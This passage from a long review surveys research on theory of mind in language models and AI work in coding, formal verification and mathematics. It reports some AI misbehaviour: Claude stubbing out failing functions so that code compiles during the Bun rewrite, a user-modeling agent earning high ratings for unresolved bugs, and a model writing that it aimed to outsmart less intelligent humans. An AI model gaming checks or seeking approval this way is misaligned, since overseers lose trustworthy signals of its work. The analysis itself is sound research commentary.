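You et al. wrote stories in which every level depends on a separate event. When GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered directly, their average accuracy fell from 73.5 percent on first-order questions to 20 percent on fourth-order ones. GPT-6 Sol, the best of them, fell from 92 to 32.5 percent. With extended thinking, the four models averaged 60.5 percent on fourth-order questions, although this figure may come from a different mix of stories. Many of the errors in direct answers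 therefore came from not working through the problem.

Most of the fourth-order errors by Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model that You and colleagues examined more closely, came from stopping partway along the chain of beliefs. In 75 percent of them, the model gave the correct answer to a shorter question, such as where Amy thinks Ben thinks the cake is.

In a small pilot, people also did very poorly on the fourth-order questions, getting 6.7 percent right, but they could not reread the stories, whereas a model can use the full text. Few jobs require four levels. Two levels are common, for instance when a contractor wonders whether a client thinks the contractor knows about a change of plan. When asked to reason step by step, the four newest models averaged 62 percent on second-order questions, compared with 90.3 percent on first-order ones.

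### Acting on what someone believes

All of these tests consist of questions about a story. In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) instead had two copies of the same model play a game built around Schelling points, which are choices people converge on without communicating because they stand out. In one round, one copy plays a tailor and the other a surgeon. Both see the words "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches", and they win only if they pick the same word.

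The best choice depends on who knows what:

- If each player knows the other's profession, both should choose "stitches", which suits a tailor and a surgeon alike.
- If the tailor knows about the surgeon but the surgeon knows nothing about the tailor, both should choose "scalpel". The surgeon has no reason to think of fabric, and the tailor should realize this.
- If neither knows the other's profession, both should choose "bicycle", the only word that has nothing to do with either job.

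Rocca and colleagues tested 14 models, most of them small, in 90 games each. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the only frontier model, made the expected choice nearly every time when one or both players knew the other's profession. When neither knew, it struggled unless prompted to think about the other player. In games where one player knew more, most of the other models coordinated on the expected word only 20 to 30 percent of the time, compared with about 6 percent for two players choosing at random. Often the better-informed player failed to allow for the other's ignorance. In some failed games, a model correctly described what both players knew but still chose the wrong word.

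Nobody has yet run the game with people, and some of the expected answers are debatable. A tailor who sees "scalpel" and "stitches" on the list could guess that the other player is a surgeon, which makes "stitches" a sensible choice even when neither player is supposed to know anything. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the scenarios, so the associations between words and professions may favor it over the other models.

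The gap between recognizing a mental state and predicting the behavior that follows from it is easiest to see in SimpleToM. Saxena and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B got nearly all of the test's mental-state questions right but most of its behavior questions wrong. Each two-sentence story includes a fact that a character has no way of knowing. For example, the soup in a sealed can has spoiled, and Mary takes the can to the checkout. The model is asked whether Mary knows that the soup is bad, whether she will pay for it or report it, and whether paying would be reasonable. A model shows the gap if it answers that Mary doesn't know and then predicts that she will report the can.

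The three models that Saxena and colleagues tested were 21 to 72 points less accurate on behavior and judgment questions combined than on mental-state questions. GPT-oss-20B got 3.1 percent of the judgment questions right, where guessing would get 50 percent. A model would score this badly if it judged characters as though they had all the information it had. But the gap varied by test. On OpenToM, which has longer stories, it was never more than 8.5 points, and on a test about mental states that change over time, one model did better on the applied questions.

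Saxena and colleagues did not compare models with people, and they tested no model larger than 20 billion parameters, so their results don't show how the strongest systems would do. Newer cheap models still have trouble. In *Jev-ToM*, Chung, Chan and colleagues (2026) gave twelve small or inexpensive models questions from nine benchmarks. GPT-5.6 Luna got 81.9 percent right on a benchmark of mental states in conversation but 49.7 percent on SimpleToM, about what guessing would score. Its average over all nine benchmarks was 70.9 percent, slightly below that of GPT-3.5, a model from 2023. The models had to reply with only an answer label, which may have lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's scores.

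### What a correct answer shows

A model that gives the right answer about Nathan and the banana may represent Nathan's belief, or it may keep a current and an outdated record of where the banana is and have learned which one to use for the question. Either would produce the same answer, so researchers have looked inside the models.

The best evidence that models represent beliefs comes from probing. Researchers record a network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a story, and train a simple classifier to predict a character's beliefs from them. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) predicted characters' beliefs this way in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*. A classifier might pick up information that the model never uses, so researchers also alter the activations to see whether the model's answers change. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) applies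 both steps to models that process images and text, and reports that altering selected parts of the network made the models more sensitive to differences in perspective.

Skeptics can reply that altering activations may change more than beliefs. *Decomposing Theory of Mind* (Chulo and Joshi, 2026) reports that steering a small model, Gemma-3-4B, raised its accuracy at attributing beliefs from 32.5 to 46.7 percent. The steering also strengthened activity associated with perceiving emotions and weakened activity associated with analysis. Chulo and Joshi infer that emotional understanding drives success at these tasks. But 46.7 percent is below the 50 percent expected from guessing between two answers, so the experiment is weak evidence about how successful models attribute beliefs.

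The rival view is that models can pass the tests with general operations such as entity tracking. Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, tested this view by giving the tracking to a separate program. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, translated each story into a starting situation and a list of actions, both written in a formal planning language. The program applied the actions one at a time, skipped any that were impossible, and recorded the situation after each. GPT-4o then answered the question from that record.

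On MMToM-QA, a test about what people in a household believe and are looking for, GPT-4o scored 61.4 percent on its own and 88.3 percent with the program. People scored 82.5 percent. Translating the story without running the program brought GPT-4o to 77.4 percent, so both steps helped. On MuMa-ToM, which involves several people, GPT-4o's score rose from 41.8 to 88.8 percent with the program, close to people's 93.5. Yi and colleagues conclude that models lose points on such benchmarks mostly because they misread the story or lose track of details, not because they reason poorly about beliefs.

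Their own results also support the other side. They inspected 40 of the remaining errors and attributed 27 to reasoning about beliefs or about what someone would otherwise have done. In one, GPT-4o concluded that Karen was looking for chips, although she had opened a microwave, seen chips and left them there. Most of the improvement on MMToM-QA came on questions about goals, where accuracy rose from 43.5 to 85.7 percent. Without help, GPT-4o had already scored 85.3 percent on questions about beliefs, and the program added less than six points.

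The program records the positions of objects, which objects each person has seen, and which remarks each has heard. This is close to the minimal theory of mind that Butterfill and Apperly describe. Yi and colleagues have shown that a simple program can keep such records. Whether doing so counts as theory of mind depends on how the term is defined.

Stronger evidence for general operations comes from studying a model's internals. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) traced how Qwen2.5-14B answers false-belief questions. They found one group of components that detects when a representation no longer matches the world, and another that retrieves the answer. They compared beliefs with photographs of a scene that has since changed, and with tasks that don't describe a situation. They conclude that general mechanisms contribute a good deal to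 the model's success, but leave open whether it also has mechanisms specific to beliefs.

The two views conflict less than they seem to. A model could represent Nathan's belief with the same components it uses for an outdated photograph, just as a calendar app can store birthdays and meetings in one database. Whether the components are shared matters most to anyone who wants to remove theory of mind from a model, because damaging shared components would also affect the model's performance on other tasks.

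Matthew Riemer and colleagues object to the benchmarks on different grounds. In the position paper that reported models predicting simple partners well but responding to them badly, they call theory-of-mind benchmarks "broken" for language models. They argue that most of these benchmarks measure *literal* theory of mind, the ability to predict what others think or do, and neglect *functional* theory of mind, the ability to choose a good action in response. A model could represent every belief in a story correctly and still choose a bad action. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results in the word game show that at least one model can use what it knows about a partner's ignorance to choose well, though its partner was a copy of itself.

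### From test scores to real work

An assistant writing to a customer at work has to notice, without being asked, that it matters whether the customer knows about a delay, and then change what it writes. The mental-state questions in SimpleToM don't test either step. Llama-3.1-8B answers those questions almost perfectly but is bad at anticipating what people do.

Developers can close some of the gap by putting the relevant belief into the prompt, as the reminder did for Llama, but this does not always work. Saxena and colleagues gave three models complete tables of the characters' mental states on the test about change over time, and the best model still answered only 42.2 percent correctly. In *Doing Things with Words* (2025), GPT-4o-mini, an older small model, received explicit descriptions of what people believed and still chose poorly among possible actions. An assistant that keeps a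 detailed profile of its user may therefore benefit little from it.

Real tasks also require many judgments in a row. If an assistant correctly judges what people know 90 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, it will make ten such judgments without a mistake only about 35 percent of the time. On FANToM, a test that uses conversations some participants partly miss, o1-preview answered every question about a conversation correctly in only 44.4 percent of cases. This inconsistency doesn't show up in an average over separate questions.

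Low scores can mislead too. Much of the difficulty in long stories is remembering who saw what, and office systems often log who opened a file or received a message. In a study by You and colleagues, four models turned each story into a record of who saw what, and a program looked up the answer. This raised accuracy on fourth-order questions from 60.5 to 83.2 percent, with extended thinking on in both cases. A model that fails the written test might therefore do well in a workplace that keeps good records.

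Test scores best predict how well a system will do jobs that resemble the tests, such as reading an email thread and reporting who has not heard about a change. They predict performance less well when the system has to find out what someone believes before it can act, as in the persuasion game MindGames, or has to decide for itself whether anyone's beliefs matter to the task.

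## Coding with clear and unclear instructions

Programmers can often state what they want in a form that a machine can check. A compiler rejects code that breaks the language's rules, a test compares a program's output with the right answer, and an old version shows how a new one should behave. With enough of these checks, a coding agent needs to know little about the person it works for. But when a user types a vague sentence or two, the agent has to guess what the user means or find out.

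### Work that a machine can check

Bun, a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, had 535,496 lines of code in the language Zig and a long list of crashes and memory leaks. Many of these bugs came from mistakes that the compiler for another language, Rust, rejects. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes having up to 64 copies of Anthropic's model Claude translate the whole program into Rust. Sumner created Bun and has worked for Anthropic since it bought the project in 2025.

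Sumner had almost everything he needed to check the result. Bun's tests make about a million checks, and they could run unchanged on the new version because they aren't written in the language of either version. When code didn't compile, the Rust compiler listed the errors, about 16,000 at one point, and copies of Claude worked through the list. Other copies compared each translated file with the original. When it was unclear how part of Bun should behave, Claude could look at the old code. After 11 days the new version passed every test. Writing for Bun, Sumner puts the cost at about $165,000 and estimates that three engineers would have needed a year.

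Sumner set out his intentions mainly at the start. He decided that fewer crashes were worth a rewrite, that Claude should translate everything at once, and that the new code should stay close to the old so that his team could maintain it. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide for the other copies of Claude. He then tried the process on 3 of the 1,448 files.

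Claude misread Sumner at least once. When told to get all the parts of the program to compile, it replaced functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins. This got rid of the errors, but Sumner obviously wanted the functions to work. He told the copies of Claude reviewing the code to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it. This rule stopped the problem within hours, and the tests would probably have exposed it later anyway.

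The tests did not cover everything that mattered. Bun lists 19 regressions, or things that worked in the old version but broke in the new one. In one case, Claude left a placeholder value of 64 where the original program had 2,048. This cut the number of filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, fewer than some real projects need. Most of the regressions came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. A closer comparison of the two versions could have caught such mistakes, but a better understanding of what Sumner wanted probably would not have helped.

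The rewrite shows that once a person has set up a very large job, doing it can require few judgments about what anyone wants. It doesn't establish that a system that knew nothing about people could have done the job, because Claude learned from human writing and had to follow instructions in English.

### Proofs about programs

A test checks a program on particular inputs, while formal verification proves that it behaves as required on every input of a certain kind. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

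The requirements came from existing fuzz tests, which feed a library large numbers of generated inputs to see whether it fails. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Anthropic turned the expected outcomes of these tests into statements to prove, namely that each program will exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, on any input under 64 megabytes. Claude wrote the proofs, and a program called Rocq checked them. In *Prediction* (2025), the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann argues that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense when it attempts a proof, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

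Here too, people had already decided what the software should do. The libraries' developers had chosen which functions to test and which conditions must always hold, and hardly anyone wants software that crashes. Public standards can serve the same purpose, because the people who wrote them have already settled what correct output looks like. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a news article in Russian, adds that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a method of compressing data, follows the published standard.

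A program can run without crashing and still do the wrong thing, such as applying an online shop's discount twice. Programmers call this a logic bug. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines these bugs as conflicts with the implicit rules about how software should work, and notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. To find the double discount, an AI system needs general knowledge of what shops are for, but not a model of this particular owner's mind. It would need that model, or an explicit answer from the owner, if the owner might have intended the two discounts to add up.

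Palina Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out in *The proof is in the spec* that a valid proof of the wrong property is still the wrong result. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells verification, so they have an interest in stressing the need for experts, but their example is fair. Before anyone can prove that a queue shared by several parts of a program is correct, someone has to decide whether items must leave in the order they arrived, whether the computer can run out of memory, and which operations must run without interruption.

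Tolmach and Klaus distinguish between a formal description that doesn't match the code and one that doesn't match what people want. In an example of the first, researchers asked Claude to formally describe how Etcd, a database that coordinates servers, keeps its copies in agreement. Claude produced something very close to the appendix of the paper that introduced the general method. The description passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Comparing it with the program's behavior could reveal the mismatch.

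A mismatch with what people want is harder to catch automatically. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study of Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs, in which specifications written by language models accepted wrong outputs and rejected correct ones. Language models used as judges missed a quarter of these failures. Someone who knows what the program is for still has to read the specification.

### A second agent that models the user

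Most users do not hand over a test suite or a formal standard. ToM-SWE, which Zhou and colleagues built for vague requests, divides the work between two agents. One writes and tests code. The other models the user and keeps a memory with three levels:

- complete records of past sessions
- an analysis of each session, including what the user intended, how the user seemed to feel and what preferences came up
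- an overall profile of the user's preferences, coding style and way of communicating

Suppose a user asks for a web scraper, a program that collects data from websites, without naming a software library. In earlier sessions, the user always chose one library over its rival. The coding agent can send a question and the conversation so far to the user-modeling agent, which has the user's overall profile and can look things up in older records, up to three times by default. The user-modeling agent replies with suggestions and a confidence score, which the coding agent takes into account. After the session, the user-modeling agent analyzes what happened and updates the profile. Keeping the two agents separate spares the coding agent a long history that might distract it, and could also be useful as a safety measure.

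Zhou and colleagues tested the system on two benchmarks of 500 tasks each, based on real issues, which are reports of problems in software projects. In one, Ambiguous SWE-bench, the agent gets a vague version of the issue and can question a simulated user, played by GPT-5, who has the full description. The agent resolves an issue if its code passes the original issue's tests. Using Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, the coding agent resolved 51.9 percent of the issues alone and 63.4 percent with the user-modeling agent.

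Stateful SWE-bench adds simulated users with habits and a history. Zhou and colleagues collected 453 sessions between developers and coding agents and derived 15 profiles from them. Each simulated user follows one profile and comes with 20 earlier sessions. Some answer only the first of several questions, and some refuse to answer anything once the work has begun. The coding agent alone resolved 18.1 percent of the issues, compared with 59.7 percent for the pair. The paper's introduction gives 13.5 and 57.4 percent, but its abstract and results section both give the higher figures.

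The coding agent alone scored almost 34 points lower on the second benchmark than on the first, while the pair scored less than 4 points lower. Part of the drop may be because the opening requests in the second benchmark are more informal. The rest is probably because the users in that benchmark are harder to get information from.

### Where the improvement comes from

A profile of the user's habits may help an agent fix a bug by helping it get missing details from the user. If the agent knows that a user will answer only one question, and only before the work starts, it can ask its most important question then. It isn't obvious how else the profile would help, since the tests don't check whether the agent used the user's favorite library, and the earlier sessions were about other work.

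The user-modeling agent may also contribute ideas about the code. Its instructions include analyzing software issues as a special case, so some of the improvement may not come from modeling the user.

The agent that could only search the records of past sessions helps separate the effect of having access to information from the effect of making inferences about the user. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, access to the records lowered the agent's success rate from 18.7 to 14.4 percent. Either the agent couldn't draw useful conclusions from the records or they distracted it from the code.

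The simulated users also rated the agents from 1 to 5, and access to the records looks more useful by this measure. With Claude Sonnet 4, the average rating was 2.57 for the coding agent alone, 3.09 for the agent that could search the records, and 3.62 for the pair. Access to the records produced about half of the improvement.

When GPT-5 nano, a small and cheap model, modeled the user, the system resolved 38.0 percent of 100 sampled issues. It could consult the same past sessions as Claude Sonnet 4 in that role, so better inference apparently makes a large difference. But when a single agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 handled both the coding and the user model, it resolved only 27.2 percent in a preliminary run. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of managing so much material in one agent. If they are right, much of the 41.6-point improvement on Stateful SWE-bench came from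 dividing the work rather than from understanding the user.

Zhou and colleagues do not report how the same agents perform with the full description of each issue, which is needed to work out how much of the harm from vague requests the user model repairs. If the coding agent could resolve 75 percent of the fully described issues, the user model would have made up about half of the loss on Ambiguous SWE-bench, compared with nearly nine tenths if the agent could resolve only 65 percent.

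The ratings are also relevant to Kumar and Garrabrant's worry that a system with a model of its auditors can win approval without doing good work. Simulated users sometimes gave a high rating when the agent had failed to resolve the issue. With Claude Sonnet 4, the rate was 8.8 percent for the coding agent alone and 21.5 percent for the pair. Zhou and colleagues consider this a strength of the system. They read 44 of the cases and concluded that the users were rewarding careful investigation and clear communication, and that the agent had not misled them.

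That may be true, but the ratings became a worse guide to whether the agent had fixed the bug. The tests were not open to this kind of influence. Anyone relying on the ratings alone would have accepted more failed work from the agent that knew the user better.

The simulated users were probably more consistent than real people, because GPT-5 rewrote the messages in the earlier sessions to fit the assigned profiles, for example by shortening a long message from a user who was supposed to be brief. The simulated users also had the full description of the issue and some hints, while a real user may know only that something is broken.

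### Seventeen developers

Zhou and colleagues also had 17 professional developers use the system for three weeks in their everyday work. The user-modeling agent made 174 suggestions in 209 sessions. The developers accepted about 86 percent of them, 74.1 percent unchanged and 12.1 percent after changes. Suggestions did much worse when the request was extremely vague, and the user model helped most when the user had already supplied a fair amount of technical context.

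These developers were real people doing real work, which makes up for some of the weaknesses of the simulation. But there was no comparison group, and Zhou and colleagues do not claim that the developers became more productive. High acceptance is also weak evidence that the system understood each individual, because many programmers would agree to suggestions as general as two that the paper quotes, which are to add tests for a new function and to keep code changes small. Offering some developers suggestions based on a colleague's profile would show how much the personal details matter.

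One participant said the system "helps me explicitly write out rules I already have in my previous conversations." If much of the system's value comes from writing out such rules, the agent may need to infer a preference only once. After the developer has confirmed the rule and saved it in a file, any coding agent can follow it without a model of the user. This works for lasting habits, such as always writing tests first, but not for a new request whose purpose the user has never explained.

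### Asking instead of inferring

In the ToM-SWE experiments, modeling the user improved a coding agent that could already ask the user questions. All the agents had instructions to ask when they were uncertain. On Ambiguous SWE-bench, where the simulated users had no special habits to work around, user modeling still added 11.5 points.

Asking good clarifying questions can require some understanding of the user. *Asking What Matters* (2026) studies this in software engineering by giving an agent one chance to question a simulated user before it starts to write code. The study examines which missing information affects success most and which questions users can answer, and uses both to train the agent. Sometimes users can't answer the questions that matter most. The owner of a small shop can probably say whether customers should be able to cancel an order, but not how the program should handle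 two cancellations that arrive at the same moment, even if the second question matters more to the code.

Designers can build some of this understanding into a fixed procedure. In *SWE-Clar* (2026), an agent plays a freelancer who questions a simulated client before building software. It is instructed to study the job description, existing code and any attachments first, then ask about whatever affects its next step, preferably one topic at a time. It must make sure it knows what to deliver, how the software will connect to other programs, what its inputs and outputs are, and what the client will accept. If something is missing, it can ask in nontechnical terms how the client will use the result.

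This checklist would suit almost any client. It reflects human knowledge that clients often can't describe an interface between two programs but can describe their own work, so the agent doesn't have to work this out. A system with little ability to model people could follow much of it.

A checklist can't cover every assumption an agent makes without noticing. The instructions in *SWE-Clar* warn about one of these, saying that the way existing code behaves is evidence of what the client wants, but not proof. Suppose an old booking program lets two people reserve the same room, and the client asks for a new version with a better calendar. An agent that takes the double bookings for granted won't ask about them, and the client may not think to mention them. The agent could notice the assumption by knowing how hotels work, or by knowing that this client runs a dormitory where guests share rooms,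 but only the second requires knowledge of the particular client.

An agent can ask questions instead of inferring much of what the user wants, if the user is patient and knows the answers and the agent can tell what is missing. This works less well when the user is busy, as some of the simulated users in Stateful SWE-bench were.

### Freelance projects

Tests can't settle whether a logo is attractive or a report is clear. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, covers this kind of work. It measures how often AI agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. In its November 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for that model and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

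The best of these agents fell short on more than half of the projects, but its score doesn't measure how often it misunderstood the client. An agent that makes a poor animation may have misjudged the client's taste, or it may have understood the request but lacked the skill to carry it out. The rapid rise in scores is just as hard to interpret, because newer models are better at many things at once.

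Running the same projects again with the client's wishes spelled out in full would help show whether the agents had missed something about what the client wanted, since scores would rise sharply only if they had.

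## Mathematics and science

Someone who wants a proof can state the theorem precisely and have a program check the answer, whereas a freelance client rarely writes down everything that matters. In 2026, AI systems working this way settled some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. But people still choose most of the problems and have to make sense of the answers.

### How a machine checks a proof

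The Swiss university EPFL defines a formal proof as a finite sequence of sentences, each of which is an axiom, an assumption or a consequence of earlier sentences by a rule of inference. The rules depend only on the form of the sentences, so a program can apply them. Many of the 2026 proofs come with versions for a checker called Lean. Suppose a mathematician wants a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even:

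1. She defines the terms. A number *n* is even if *n* = *k* + *k* for some whole number *k*.
2. She states the theorem: if *m* and *n* are even, then *m* + *n* is even.
3. An AI system writes a proof. Since *m* and *n* are even, *m* = *a* + *a* and *n* = *b* + *b* for some whole numbers *a* and *b*. The system proposes *a* + *b* as the number whose double is *m* + *n*.
4. Lean's kernel, the small core program that checks each step, confirms from the rules of arithmetic that (*a* + *a*) + (*b* + *b*) = (*a* + *b*) + (*a* + *b*).
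5. Lean lists the axioms that the proof relied on, and the mathematician makes sure that there is nothing odd among them.

If the system had proposed *a* × *b*, the proof would have failed at step 4, however persuasively the system explained it. A system could still exploit a bug in the checker, but that would require it to understand software rather than people.

The fifth step matters because Lean lets its users add axioms. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) describes a Lean statement of the classification of finite simple groups that used an axiom that lets users omit any proof. The purpose was to state the theorem without proving it, but a supposed proof that relied on the same axiom would be worthless.

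As in software verification, people also have to check the specification, which here means the first two steps. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), points out that Lean cannot check whether the theorem in its code is the one in the accompanying paper. The two sometimes differ. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, a conjecture about how long it takes to solve certain logic puzzles. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the Lean version proves a slightly weaker bound than the paper does. Someone had to read both statements to confirm that both bounds refute the hypothesis.

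Reading a theorem's statement is much less work than reading its proof. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) describes a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's models, that runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line per second without stopping would take about 200 days.

### A new theorem and an old one

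The proofs of VP ≠ VNP show that a human judge has little to do. The theorem concerns two quantities computed from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Both are built from the same products, but the determinant subtracts some of them while the permanent adds them all. For the grid containing the numbers 1 to 9 in order, the determinant is 0 and the permanent is 450, as Gil (2026) shows in *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*. There are fast ways to compute the determinant of a large grid. In the late 1970s Leslie Valiant conjectured that there is no comparably fast way to compute the permanent using only addition and multiplication.

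Anthropic released a proof on November 23, 2026, and OpenAI released another later that day, as Aaronson reported in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Anthropic's proof shows that for a grid with *n* rows, the number of operations must grow at least as fast as exp(*c*(log *n*)<sup>4/3</sup>) for some positive constant *c*. This bound eventually exceeds any polynomial *n<sup>k</sup>*, because *n<sup>k</sup>* equals exp(*k* log *n*) and (log *n*)<sup>4/3</sup> grows faster than log *n*. OpenAI's proof has 5/4 in place of 4/3, which gives a weaker bound that still outgrows every polynomial.

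Anthropic's 70-page paper lists Claude as its only author. According to 新智元, Lean had checked all 73,000 lines of code before any mathematician had read through the proof. Aaronson considers this a higher standard of certainty than journals normally require. Readers still have to check the definitions, such as whether the calculations may use fixed constants. If the Lean version had excluded constants, it would have covered fewer methods of calculation and so proved less.

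Axiom Math, an AI company, gave its agents an existing human proof to translate into Lean code, whereas Claude and OpenAI's model had only a theorem to prove. The proof classifies the finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of all finite groups. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes the original proof as about 15,000 pages long, spread over more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. In 24 days, dozens of agents directed by the company's engineers and mathematicians produced 43.1 million lines of Lean.

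Mathematicians write proofs for other mathematicians and leave a lot out. 韩 (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, reports that, in an earlier project, researchers at Tsinghua University and a colleague at Warwick formalized four theorems on the way to the same classification. In the written proofs, mathematicians had omitted conditions they had stated earlier, or assumed readers would see that two definitions were equivalent. Specialists also correct misprints without noticing them. The system had to make all of this explicit and passed doubtful points to people.

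Filling such gaps is a form of pragmatics, since the system has to work out what an author meant beyond the literal words. The system may rely more on the field's conventions than on any model of the particular author. Mistakes about the author's meaning also matter less with the checker, because any reading will do if it leads to a valid proof of the right theorem.

虎嗅's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) reports that Axiom's system found 34 major flaws in the published arguments. One was that Walter's 1986 proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem relied on a claim that is false for a particular group. Even a perfect model of what Walter had in mind would only have reproduced this mistake. Axiom worked with two specialists, Lyons and Solomon, to prove a new theorem that filled the gap.

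### Measurement in place of a judge

Scientific claims can rarely be proved, but they can often be checked against measurements. CASP, a regular contest in predicting the shapes of proteins, uses proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published. A program compares the predicted positions of atoms with the measured ones, so the score doesn't depend on whether anyone finds a prediction plausible. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 reached a median score of 92.4 out of 100.

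A measurement replaces a human judge less completely than a proof checker does. Instruments make errors, and a good result may be luck. Someone also has to choose what to measure, and may choose badly. For example, a drug can improve a blood test result without helping patients live longer. But a system still can't change the shape of a protein by learning more about the scientists.

### Skill without human examples

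Proving a theorem may require no model of anyone's mind, but the systems that produced the 2026 proofs had learned from human writing, as had the system that rewrote Bun. To find out whether such learning is necessary, we have to look at systems that did not learn from human writing.

The best-known example is AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017. DeepMind gave it the rules of chess, Go or shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) but no human games. It began by playing random moves against itself. Before each move, it searched through possible continuations. A neural network learned to predict which moves the search would select and who would win. As the network improved, the search also improved and produced better games for the network to learn from. In a match of 1,000 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6.

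In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) trained one network on the games of human experts and another, AlphaGo Zero, through self-play. AlphaGo Zero was worse at predicting experts' moves but was the stronger player.

Mathematics also has exact rules, but a system that starts with random attempts has less to learn from. Some random chess games end in checkmate, whereas random Lean code almost never proves anything interesting. AlphaGeometry (Trinh et al., *Solving Olympiad Geometry without Human Demonstrations*, 2024) avoided this problem in one small field. A program drew random figures, deduced facts about them and turned the results into about 100 million theorems with proofs. A language model trained only on this material, with no human text, worked with the deduction program to solve 25 of 30 olympiad problems. People still supplied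 the rules of deduction and translated the problems.

Work on broader reasoning usually starts from a model trained on human writing. The Chinese company DeepSeek built DeepSeek-R1-Zero, released in January 2025, from a language model trained on trillions of words and word fragments, most of them presumably written by people. The last stage of training used no human solutions. The model tried problems, and DeepSeek used simple rules to reward correct final answers. The model's score on a difficult mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent.

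*Absolute Zero* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) goes further by having a model invent its own programming puzzles, with a program to check the solutions. The starting models had again learned from human text, which affected what they wrote. While inventing a puzzle, a version based on Llama-3.1-8B wrote that it aimed to outsmart less intelligent humans. It would not have learned about humans from the puzzles themselves.

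"Without human examples" can therefore mean two different things. AlphaZero trained without any human games, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero only lacked human solutions during its final training. The systems behind the 2026 proofs resemble DeepSeek's model more than AlphaZero. They learned mathematics from a body of writing that also describes what people want and believe, so their success doesn't show whether they could have found the proofs after training on mathematics alone. Developers could test this by removing the non-mathematical writing from the training data.

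### Choosing a question

A proof checker can establish that a theorem is true, but not that it is worth caring about. The 3SUM problem asks whether a list of *n* numbers contains three that add up to zero. The textbook method takes about *n*<sup>2</sup> steps. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presents an algorithm, discovered by Claude, that takes about *n*<sup>1.9992</sup>. For a million numbers, this would save about one percent of the steps if both methods had the same overhead.

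The result matters because researchers had assumed for decades that the exponent could not go below 2. They had also used *reductions*, ways of turning one problem into another, to show that many other problems were hard if 3SUM was. Reductions also work in the other direction, so a faster way to solve 3SUM speeds up many other problems. A system could work that out from the mathematics. To understand why the original assumption attracted so much attention, it would need to know something about the researchers, though it could learn this from a survey article.

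According to Alman and Vassilevska Williams, an Anthropic employee was using an internal Claude model to study open problems in cryptography. The task was to verify and improve some constructions that relied on a related problem being hard. The model instead found a fast algorithm for that problem, in a session of 16 million tokens (words or pieces of words) with no human input. People chose the research area, but no one had asked for this result, which was more important than what they had requested.

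A better model of experts may not help a system choose research questions. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces a note written about two years earlier on why people believed the 3SUM assumption. The reasons included many failed attempts to find a faster algorithm and the writer's own opinion. A system that predicted experts perfectly would have advised against looking for the faster algorithm that Claude found.

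In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a solution to a quantum computing problem that Aaronson and a colleague had posed in 2007. Aaronson writes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that the answer was the opposite of what most of those who had considered the problem expected.

### Tests of research judgment

Researchers have tried to measure whether AI systems can tell good research from bad. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models 92 pairs of AI safety proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for humans. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and a third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

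With 92 pairs, a score of 60 percent has a margin of error of about 10 points, so even the best model may have done little better than guessing. The decline in the rerun may also be partly due to chance. But there is no sign that progress in mathematics carried over to this test.

It is less clear what the test measures, because a model could score well either by judging the proposals on their merits or by predicting what experts like. Suppose the experts' labels match the proposal that would work better in 75 percent of the pairs. A model that always picked the better proposal would then score 75 percent, slightly below the human estimate, whereas a model that imitated the experts, including their mistakes, could score 100 percent.

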